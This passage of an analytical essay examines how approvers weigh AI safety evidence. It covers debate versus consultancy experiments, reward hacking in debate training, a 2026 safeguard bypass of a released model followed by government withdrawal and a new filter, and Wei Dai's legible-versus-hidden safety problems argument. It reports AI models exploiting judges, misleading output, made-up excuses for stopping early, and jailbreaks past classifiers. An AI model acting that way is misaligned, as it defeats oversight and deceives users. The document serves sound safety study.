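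Some increase in confidence was reasonable, since the AI was usually right, and confidence rose less when it was wrong. But the participants' research should have exposed more of the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A board member could make the same mistake by checking three statements in a safety case, finding them accurate, and then trusting an unchecked fourth on which the conclusion depends. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer scored 73%, about the same as everyone else, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the others' scores.

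Recchia and colleagues also describe "implicit consultancy", in which a judge who knows or can guess the adviser's claim leans towards it before checking anything. Their example is a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares its developer's goals. An approver who receives a request to release a model can tell from the request what the developer believes.

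### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Two recent papers compared debate with consultancy for people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with 507 people in total. Each person judged one case, with Claude Opus 4.5 as either the adviser or both debaters.

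| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In Rahman's experiment, debate outperformed consultancy by ten percentage points. The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

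In Carro's experiment, the improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028) and the small decline after consultancy was not. But the two groups differed in starting accuracy. The debate group began well below 50%, and people who had merely guessed badly would tend to move back towards 50% on a second try. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +24 points. The experiment is better evidence that debate helped its judges than that debate works better than consultancy.

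Rahman and colleagues give enough detail to work out how informative it is that a consultant has won over a judge. When the consultant was right, judges ended up on its side in 183 of 218 sessions, or 84%. When it was wrong, they did so in 144 of 230, or 63%:

0.84 / 0.63 ≈ 1.3

That likelihood ratio is weak. If a system had a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a judge of this quality accepted the developer's case that it was safe, the chance would fall only to about 16%. Rejection was more informative, since judges rejected a wrong consultant 2.3 times as often as a right one. Among people who started with the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

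Boards decide as groups, and Carro and colleagues also have some evidence on group judgment. When they pooled the verdicts of people who had read debates, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A board could therefore record each member's view before discussion and lose little accuracy.

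### Style in a two-sided argument

An opponent in a debate can challenge a false claim, but may be less able to counter a persuasive style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: anchoring (making early information dominate what follows), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

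On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant, so the study can't establish which techniques worked.

Several features of the design may have made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The longer speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so readers who found them more convincing weren't necessarily responding to length. The other side's speeches stayed the same, whereas a real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant.

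People who correctly identified which side had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people from it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, when people may have been more inclined to see tricks on the side they had rejected.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were harder. If at least half of the gap comes from speaking order, presenting first to a board gives an advantage at least as large as the persuasive techniques do.

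### When the judge is an AI model

AI judges are cheaper than people and could review far more evidence, so developers or regulators might use them to review safety cases. But they don't benefit from debate as reliably as people do. In Carro's study, a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other AI judges showed no significant change.

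In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. They used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's solutions. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The critic could endorse the solution, so neither side had to argue for something it thought false.

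Debate was better than consultancy for three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The gains came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added almost nothing. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes. Once a critic had spoken in those pairs, the judge checked the solution far less often and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues caution that this explanation rests on only five pairs.

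They were interested in using debate to train models, with the judge's verdicts as rewards, but they didn't train one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key.

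In early runs, the critic exploited the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms, and it won almost every debate until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think training by debate will probably lead to such exploitation unless something restrains the players. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining valid objections that need more than 150 words.

### Why the results differ

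Debate has helped most when the judge lacked evidence that the advisers had. In the experiments with hidden stories, a debater could quote the passage that settled the question. Carro's human judges knew little about the topics, so they could learn a lot from the arguments, but many of the AI judges started at around 85% and had little room to improve. When the judge can already see everything, as in Elasky's experiment, a critic can contribute only skill, and some critics weren't skilled enough to help.

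A lone adviser can exploit or overturn a judge's prior beliefs. The freelancers in Recchia's study grew more confident in a wrong answer because they expected the AI to be right. Many judges in Rahman's study gave up a correct belief when a consultant argued against it. Debate gives a judge with a mistaken prior belief at least some reason to reconsider it, though it doesn't remove prior beliefs.

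A wider gap in ability between adviser and judge can help or hurt the judge. A more capable consultant is more dangerous because it also persuades judges of wrong answers. A more capable critic helps by finding more mistakes, but only if the judge can follow the criticism. Difficulty following it may explain why the smallest AI judges got worse, but not why ordinary people, who were presumably even further behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics, got better.

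An opponent's most consistent benefit is that it can reveal what the other side left out. Consultants in Michael's experiment misled judges by obscuring evidence, and a single independent critique produced most of the improvement in Elasky's experiment. In the earlier example of a developer that ran ten tests and showed three passes, a critic who had seen all ten results could tell the board about the other seven.

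### How far this applies to approvers

The case against relying on a single advocate probably also applies to decisions about AI safety. Judges in these experiments accepted a large share of wrong answers from a lone adviser, even when they could ask questions, and doing their own research didn't fix the problem. An approver who hears only from the developer has no obvious protection against this. One competent written critique also seems likely to help more than several further rounds of argument.

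However, the critic would need the same access as the developer. In most of the experiments, both debaters had read the same material and were equally capable, usually because they were the same AI model. An outside evaluator with six weeks and a confidentiality agreement is a much weaker opponent, so Goldman's caution about judging experts by who wins the argument applies more strongly.

The experiments are too pessimistic as a guide to real approvals because Wen's evaluators had only three minutes, while an approver can take weeks, commission a new test or call in a specialist. They are also too optimistic because their tasks were far simpler. An evaluator can check a claim about a story against one passage, but a safety case may depend on hundreds of results and on assumptions about how people will use the system.

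The most important difference is that the experimental questions had known answers. When judges went wrong, researchers could adjust the word limit and try again, but an approver may learn of a mistake only after serious harm, if at all. Known answers also meant that, for most questions, the advisers' material contained the truth and one of them could point it out. With a new AI model, the decisive fact may still be undiscovered. If neither the developer nor its critic has noticed that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, it will not come up in their debate.

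## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, US officials faced in practice the problem that weak judges face in experiments. Amazon told them that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards on a new Anthropic model, and the officials had about a day to decide what to do. This time the evidence that was easiest to understand suggested danger, so giving it too much weight would mean blocking a model that should have stayed in use.

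### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

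The warning reached the government almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, though he did not directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026).

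At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes but gave no details of the threat, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An export-control order followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

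On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What the demonstration could tell officials

Amazon's researchers used carefully chosen prompts to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This was excellent evidence that people could get past a safeguard. If "safe" means that no bypass exists, a safe system could not have produced this result, so the likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe was zero, which is as strong as evidence can be.

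Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably couldn't stop every bypass, so an official who had read the announcement should already have been nearly certain that one existed. The new information was that a capable team had found one within about two days.

Anthropic tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could. The bypass alone did not show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on the market.

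Suppose an official hears that a bypass exists and estimates a 20% chance that it gives attackers something new. The table uses illustrative figures to show how much different results should change that estimate.

| What researchers do with the bypass | Probability if it adds nothing new | Probability if it adds something new | Likelihood ratio | Chance afterwards that it adds something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
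| Produce a demonstration that other models can match | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 20.9% |
| Succeed at an attack that other models almost always fail | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 92.6% |
| Attempt such an attack and fail | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 11.2% |

Amazon's demonstration belongs in the top row if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes only one test, a comparison on Amazon's own examples. That comparison shows that what Amazon obtained was ordinary. It doesn't show whether someone could have obtained more with the same method, so a harder test would have been informative whatever its result.

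Anthropic is also an interested party. The order had shut down its main new product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could remain a concern during the sale.

### The government's case and the experts' reply

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger of the models being used by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Harvard Law Review thought it odd that the letter relied on a rule specific to military intelligence uses.

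David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation on X. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. This argument assumes that the bypass gave access to the cyberweapon, but the dispute is about whether it did so or only unlocked the kind of help any model gives.

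Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 had signed an open letter against the order by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday 16 June, when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories accepted that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but said they "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

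Only one outside expert seems to have read Amazon's paper by then. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, had received it from Anthropic. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help with code whose flaws were already known or deliberately planted. She argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She said her colleagues had signed the letter without seeing the paper, so their signatures add little support for her reading of it. The signatures are better evidence of what rival models can do, since many signatories use those models every day.

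A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, pointed out that four of the letter's signatories, including Moussouris, had contributed in April to a paper warning of a surge in AI-discovered vulnerabilities. It accused the industry of exaggerating the threat to sell preparedness and playing it down to keep a product. The two positions are compatible, because AI could make hacking much easier in general even if this bypass added almost nothing. But commercial interests are a reason to discount the letter somewhat, as they are with Anthropic's tests.

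### A filter for one technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is good evidence about that technique but almost none about others, because a filter built to stop one known method would probably score 99% against it whether or not it could stop others.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the rest, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

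1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack enough detail to help an attacker, and it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, so the real risk may be much lower. More informative evidence would come from skilled people trying new ways to get past the filter. Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to submit new bypasses, which could provide some of this evidence.

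The filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic gives no figure for these false alarms to compare with the 99%. When the filter blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the eight models that could produce the same exploit demonstration. If the demonstration revealed little added danger, blocking it did little to reduce danger.

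Lutnick nevertheless withdrew the order after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though that wording is Anthropic's. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the bypass had supposedly discredited.

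### Four criteria for rating a bypass

Companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a standard based on four criteria. The last column is a rough rating of Amazon's finding, based on what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about it.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
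|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Low, since other models matched it |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | Low, since it exposed one narrow behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack | Fairly low, since the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could obtain the technique | Probably high, since the prompts were ordinary |

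A demonstration makes it obvious that a bypass exists, but an approver has to assess separately how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The capability-gain criterion requires that comparison. It needn't take long, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported on the evening of the order that other models could do the same.

Because capability gain is scored against existing tools, the same bypass gets a lower score as rival companies release stronger models, even if it helps an attacker just as much. Combining the criteria could also mislead. On a scale of 1 to 5, a bypass that gave experts an enormous advantage but was narrow, laborious and secret would score 5, 1, 1 and 1. Its average would be 2, the same as that of a bypass that scored 2 on everything. Anthropic doesn't say in its outline whether there will be a combined score,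 and it concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. The standard would also rate products made by the companies drafting it.

### Who tests models for the US government

An approver who distrusted the companies' ratings would need independent testers. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but its position has weakened during 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented Trump's executive order on AI. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but has not published it.

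According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 a few days before the withdrawal but to have had little influence on the decision. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, testified to Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. House members had written to the Commerce Department in June to ask about the technical evaluation behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

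The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual allocation was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

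Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the testers more prominence and money. Both could happen. Testers are of limited use to an approver if nobody consults them or if they have to please their superiors. Publishing the results would at least let outside specialists see whether a decision matched the evidence.

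### Why officials acted

Caution is the most charitable explanation for the June order. If leaving a dangerous model in use does ten times as much harm as withdrawing a harmless one, an official should withdraw any model with more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of being dangerous. The official in the earlier example already put the chance at 20%, and raised it only to 20.9% after seeing the demonstration by Amazon's researchers. Caution can therefore justify the order, but most of the justification existed before the demonstration. It would also have applied on 9 June, yet a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release by then.

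If officials had believed that the safeguards completely blocked access to Mythos's abilities, they had good reason to reconsider that week. A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the warning. A developer's reaction to bad news is evidence about how it will handle the next problem, although a developer would also be likely to dismiss a finding that really was minor.

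A less charitable explanation for the order is the feud between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security concerns were driving the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that Sacks denied any connection. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the motive was hard to determine.

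Amazon's role is puzzling because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. A warning that goes against the speaker's financial interest deserves more trust, and officials may have trusted this one more for that reason. But Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, and the order covered only Anthropic's. An administration official told Axios that no other models had reached the level of Mythos.

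The order may also have been in preparation before Amazon found anything. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that officials were angry because Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on the list it had shown them. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls. Gizmodo noted that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, whose version makes Amazon's tip look less decisive.

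If the Post is right, the demonstration mainly gave officials a reason they could state in public, and the case doesn't show that they misjudged the demonstration. If Herrera and Nolan are right that Jassy's call started the process that led to the withdrawal, legibility bias is a plausible part of the explanation. Jassy could describe a successful bypass in a minute. The evidence on the other side was thousands of hours of testing that had found no method of unlocking a wide range of hacking abilities, and a comparison with other models. Officials had to ask for that comparison or accept Anthropic's. The public record doesn't show how much weight they gave to each side.

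A vivid sign of danger can mislead an approver as much as a reassuring score can, and the mistake is easier to defend because it looks cautious. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost access to it for at least two weeks, while the eight models that could produce the same demonstration stayed available throughout.

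## Whether solving visible problems speeds up unsafe deployment

The US government lifted its order on Fable 5 after Anthropic built a filter for the one bypass that officials knew about. Seven months before that order, Wei Dai had described how a similar pattern could end in disaster with much more powerful AI. If leaders hold back AI systems only for problems they can see, a researcher who solves one of those problems may remove the last obstacle to releasing an unsafe system.

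### Dai's argument

Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, made this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Dai calls a safety problem "legible", or visible, if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can at least understand it. A problem is hidden if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai accepts that most problems fall between the two.

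1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains open.
2. They may well release it while a problem they don't understand remains open.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Dai considers direct work on hidden problems better, but thinks a solution is unlikely to reach products while decision-makers can't see what it is for. Dai's top priority is to make hidden problems visible, which is "almost as good as solving" them.

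Dai's examples of visible problems include models that help people build bioweapons on demand. The original post gave no examples of hidden problems because Dai expected readers to misunderstand or dismiss a real one. So many people asked for examples that Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, five days later.

One problem on the list is economic. If advanced AI systems can coordinate much better than people, very large organisations may gain an advantage over small ones, and wealth and power may end up in few hands, even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. Another problem is philosophical competence. People may rely on AI for safety research and for moral questions about the long-term future, and an AI that reasons badly about philosophy could lead them into catastrophic mistakes. Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief notes, that the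 welfare of AI systems may be a third such problem, since solving it may depend on understanding consciousness.

The argument also applies to campaigning. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns the public about advanced AI, focuses too much on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If someone found a convincing solution to that problem, the public would see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though other serious problems would remain.

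### What two years are worth

Suppose the few people working on a hidden problem have a 10% chance of solving it each year. One visible problem is also open, and leaders will release the system as soon as someone solves it. At the current pace that will happen in year 5, but with extra researchers it will happen in year 3. The chance that the hidden problem is still unsolved at release is then

Year 5: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

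Year 3: 0.9³ ≈ 73%

The extra researchers succeed, and their success makes it 14 percentage points more likely that the system goes out with the hidden problem unsolved.

This effect occurs only if the visible problem is the last one holding up the release. If a second visible problem would delay the release until year 5 anyway, solving the first one sooner does no harm.

It also depends on how hard the hidden problem is. Dai thinks at least one hidden problem probably can't be solved, or reduced to an acceptable risk, without a pause that might last several decades. If the yearly chance of a solution is only 2.5%, the problem is 93% likely to be unsolved in year 3 and 88% likely in year 5, so losing two years makes little difference. Dai's pessimism therefore weakens the case against solving visible problems. It is also a further reason to tell leaders about hidden ones, because only a very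 long delay would help.

### If leaders would not have waited

Now suppose leaders would release the system in year 3 whatever happened. The extra researchers' work would then help and do no harm, because they would solve the visible problem, and the hidden one is 73% likely to be unsolved with or without them.

Nobody knows in advance which kind of leader they are dealing with. Let *q* be the chance that leaders would have waited until year 5, *H* the harm from releasing the system with the hidden problem unsolved, and *V* the harm from releasing it with the visible one unsolved. The extra work does more harm than good if

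0.14 × q × H > (1 − q) × V

| Harm from the visible problem, compared with the hidden one | Extra work does net harm if the chance that leaders would have waited is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 88% |
| One tenth | 42% |
| One hundredth | 7% |

Someone working on a visible problem that could itself cause a catastrophe can ignore Dai's argument unless they are very confident that leaders would delay deployment until the problem is solved. The argument is much more convincing for faults that embarrass a company without endangering many people. For example, Dai suggests that "wokeness" is the problem most likely to delay a release at Elon Musk's company xAI.

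Many of the replies to Dai's post doubted that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved before deploying AI. One commenter called this premise the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance that it had catastrophic unsolved problems. A third observed that software companies have long released products early and relied on users to find the bugs, because they can fix them later.

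Another reply concerned the event that had prompted the post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's announcement that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that describes it. Dai felt "inexplicably bad" at the news, despite having long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a mediocre document, and that without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

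Dai answered the general objection by narrowing the claim. If leaders ignore some visible problems, the argument applies only to those "actually likely to gate deployment". This fixes the logic, but the argument no longer covers problems that leaders would ignore, possibly including Carlsmith's. Researchers would also have to predict which problems leaders will want solved before deployment, and a wrong guess could lead them to abandon useful work.

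Developers release models with known faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that often produce extremely misleading output on very hard tasks and sometimes make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. It is based mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both commercial products. But a leader willing to sell a model that exaggerates its work might still hold back one that could kill people. A commenter on Dai's post similarly said that current releases aren't very dangerous.

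Written safety policies don't guarantee that a company would delay deployment either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and he sees nothing in it likely to constrain the company in an important way. He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it believes is right, so whether it would delay depends on its leaders' judgement at the time.

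### Effects on the hidden problems themselves

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of Dai's view but worried less about timing. He thought work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. His main example was RLHF, the training method that rewards answers people like. The 2024 essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* supports this view by arguing that RLHF makes AI more capable while hiding its misalignment. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which such training made wrong answers more convincing, is some evidence for this, although its set-up had serious faults.

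Wentworth's objection to RLHF doesn't depend on leaders waiting. Suppose RLHF made a model's faults so hard to notice that the yearly chance of solving the hidden problem fell from 10% to 5%. The problem would then be 77% likely to remain unsolved in year 5, which is worse than releasing the system in year 3 at the original 10% rate.

Work on visible problems can also help with hidden ones. Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, but Christiano didn't take part in the discussion, so the wording is Dai's. On this view, aligning today's models is a prerequisite for aligning much more capable ones, because researchers gain the knowledge and skills they will need. In the example, those skills would have to raise the yearly chance of solving the hidden problem from 10% to about 16% to make up for the two lost years. Dai questions how much one problem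 depends on the other, and would also ask Christiano whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Some hidden problems may become visible without anyone's help. One commenter said that much of Dai's reasoning appears in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris chooses projects by imagining a company about to deploy a transformative AI and asking what research done now would improve its plans. Researchers who think this way expect many problems to become obvious as AI gets more capable, and want to have solutions ready by then. Dai is less optimistic about philosophical problems, which may never cause a failure that a chief executive would recognise.

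Problems may also be obscure because they matter less. A commenter warned that, if so, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples of problems that had once looked esoteric and now looked important. Dai's later list was partly a response to such requests. Dai says some of the problems on it have become more visible over time, though that doesn't show they were important.

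The same commenter thought that people could leave most of the philosophical problems until after they had built an advanced AI, provided the AI let them correct it. Dai's concern about philosophical competence applies here because people who postpone hard questions will probably ask the AI to help answer them. Dai was still raising this concern in a 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which discusses whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Postponement is risky if wisdom does lag, but otherwise much of the philosophical part of Dai's list could reasonably wait.

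### Is making a problem visible almost as good as solving it?

Dai's claim follows from the first premise. If leaders never release a system while a visible problem is open, then once a problem is made visible, they won't release the system until someone solves it. The drawback is the delay, which could be long. A problem with a 10% chance of being solved each year takes ten years to solve on average.

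Suppose there is a 50% chance that leaders would wait as long as it took, and that otherwise they would release the system in year 5. The chance of a release with the problem unsolved is then

0.5 × 0.59 ≈ 30%

That is half of the 59% for a problem that stays hidden, but well above the 0% for a problem already solved. The chance that leaders would wait has to be about 92% to bring the figure within five percentage points of that 0%. Leaders who would delay a launch by a few months for a quick fix may refuse to delay it by a decade, particularly if a rival is close behind.

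Visibility could also attract researchers. One reply to Dai argued that problems tend to become easier to solve as they become more visible, for instance because people can run experiments on them. If the yearly chance of a solution rose to 30%, the average wait would fall to just over three years. Even if leaders refused to wait and released the system in year 5, there would be only a 17% chance that the problem was still unsolved. Dai's claim is therefore most plausible for problems that researchers can solve quickly once they notice them, and least plausible for deep philosophical problems, which are prominent among Dai's own examples.

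Dai concludes that people worried about extinction should move on from a problem once it becomes visible, because solving it may then start to do harm if other hidden problems remain. If many of them did, the newly visible problem would take longer to solve, and leaders would have to be even more patient. A commenter objected that problems usually become visible gradually and that working on a half-visible problem is a good way to make it more visible.

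Dai also suggested that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they are judging safety only by the problems they can see. A leader could accept this without understanding any particular hidden problem, much as Milgrom's buyer can distrust a salesman's silence without knowing what he has left out. But the buyer knows what complete information would look like, whereas a leader can't ask for a list of problems that nobody has noticed. A leader also couldn't wait until no hidden problems might exist, because that would mean never releasing anything.

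### What release decisions could reveal

The best support for the first premise would be a case where a developer held back a model that was ready for sale because of a named safety problem, even though rivals were about to launch, and released it soon after solving the problem. A single case could be a coincidence, but a series in which slower fixes led to longer delays would be hard to explain any other way. Cases where a fix arrived early would be even more useful for testing the timing argument. If the launch also moved forward, the problem had been setting the date; otherwise, solving it sooner did not speed up deployment.

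Evidence against the premise would include launches that go ahead on schedule even though the system card lists a serious unsolved problem, launch dates that follow rivals' announcements, and danger thresholds that a company relaxes when a model reaches them. McCaslin and colleagues observed that some safety teams had only hours or days to consider their results before a release, which suggests that the company had already set the date in those cases.

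The second premise would be weaker if boards delayed releases without citing a particular fault, because nobody could show that the system was safe. These delays would allow some of the time for work on hidden problems that Dai fears will otherwise be lost.

A company's public explanation isn't enough to establish why it delayed a launch, because citing safety sounds better than admitting the product is unfinished. Dated internal records of the planned launch, the discovery of the problem and the fix would be much more informative. Models close to a developer's own danger thresholds matter most, since leaders have little reason to delay a harmless model to fix a fault. Even a genuine delay may apply only to the public release. As one commenter pointed out to Dai, a catastrophe could begin during training or testing, before customers have access to the model.

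## Ways to make approval depend on informative evidence

Dai fears that leaders will judge AI safety only by what they can see. Rules that give them better evidence might improve their decisions. Reformers have suggested, among other rules, requiring developers to record their doubts and giving outside reviewers access to the model. Each of these checks takes skill to do well, but leaders can easily see that it was done, so any of them could become one more piece of legible evidence.

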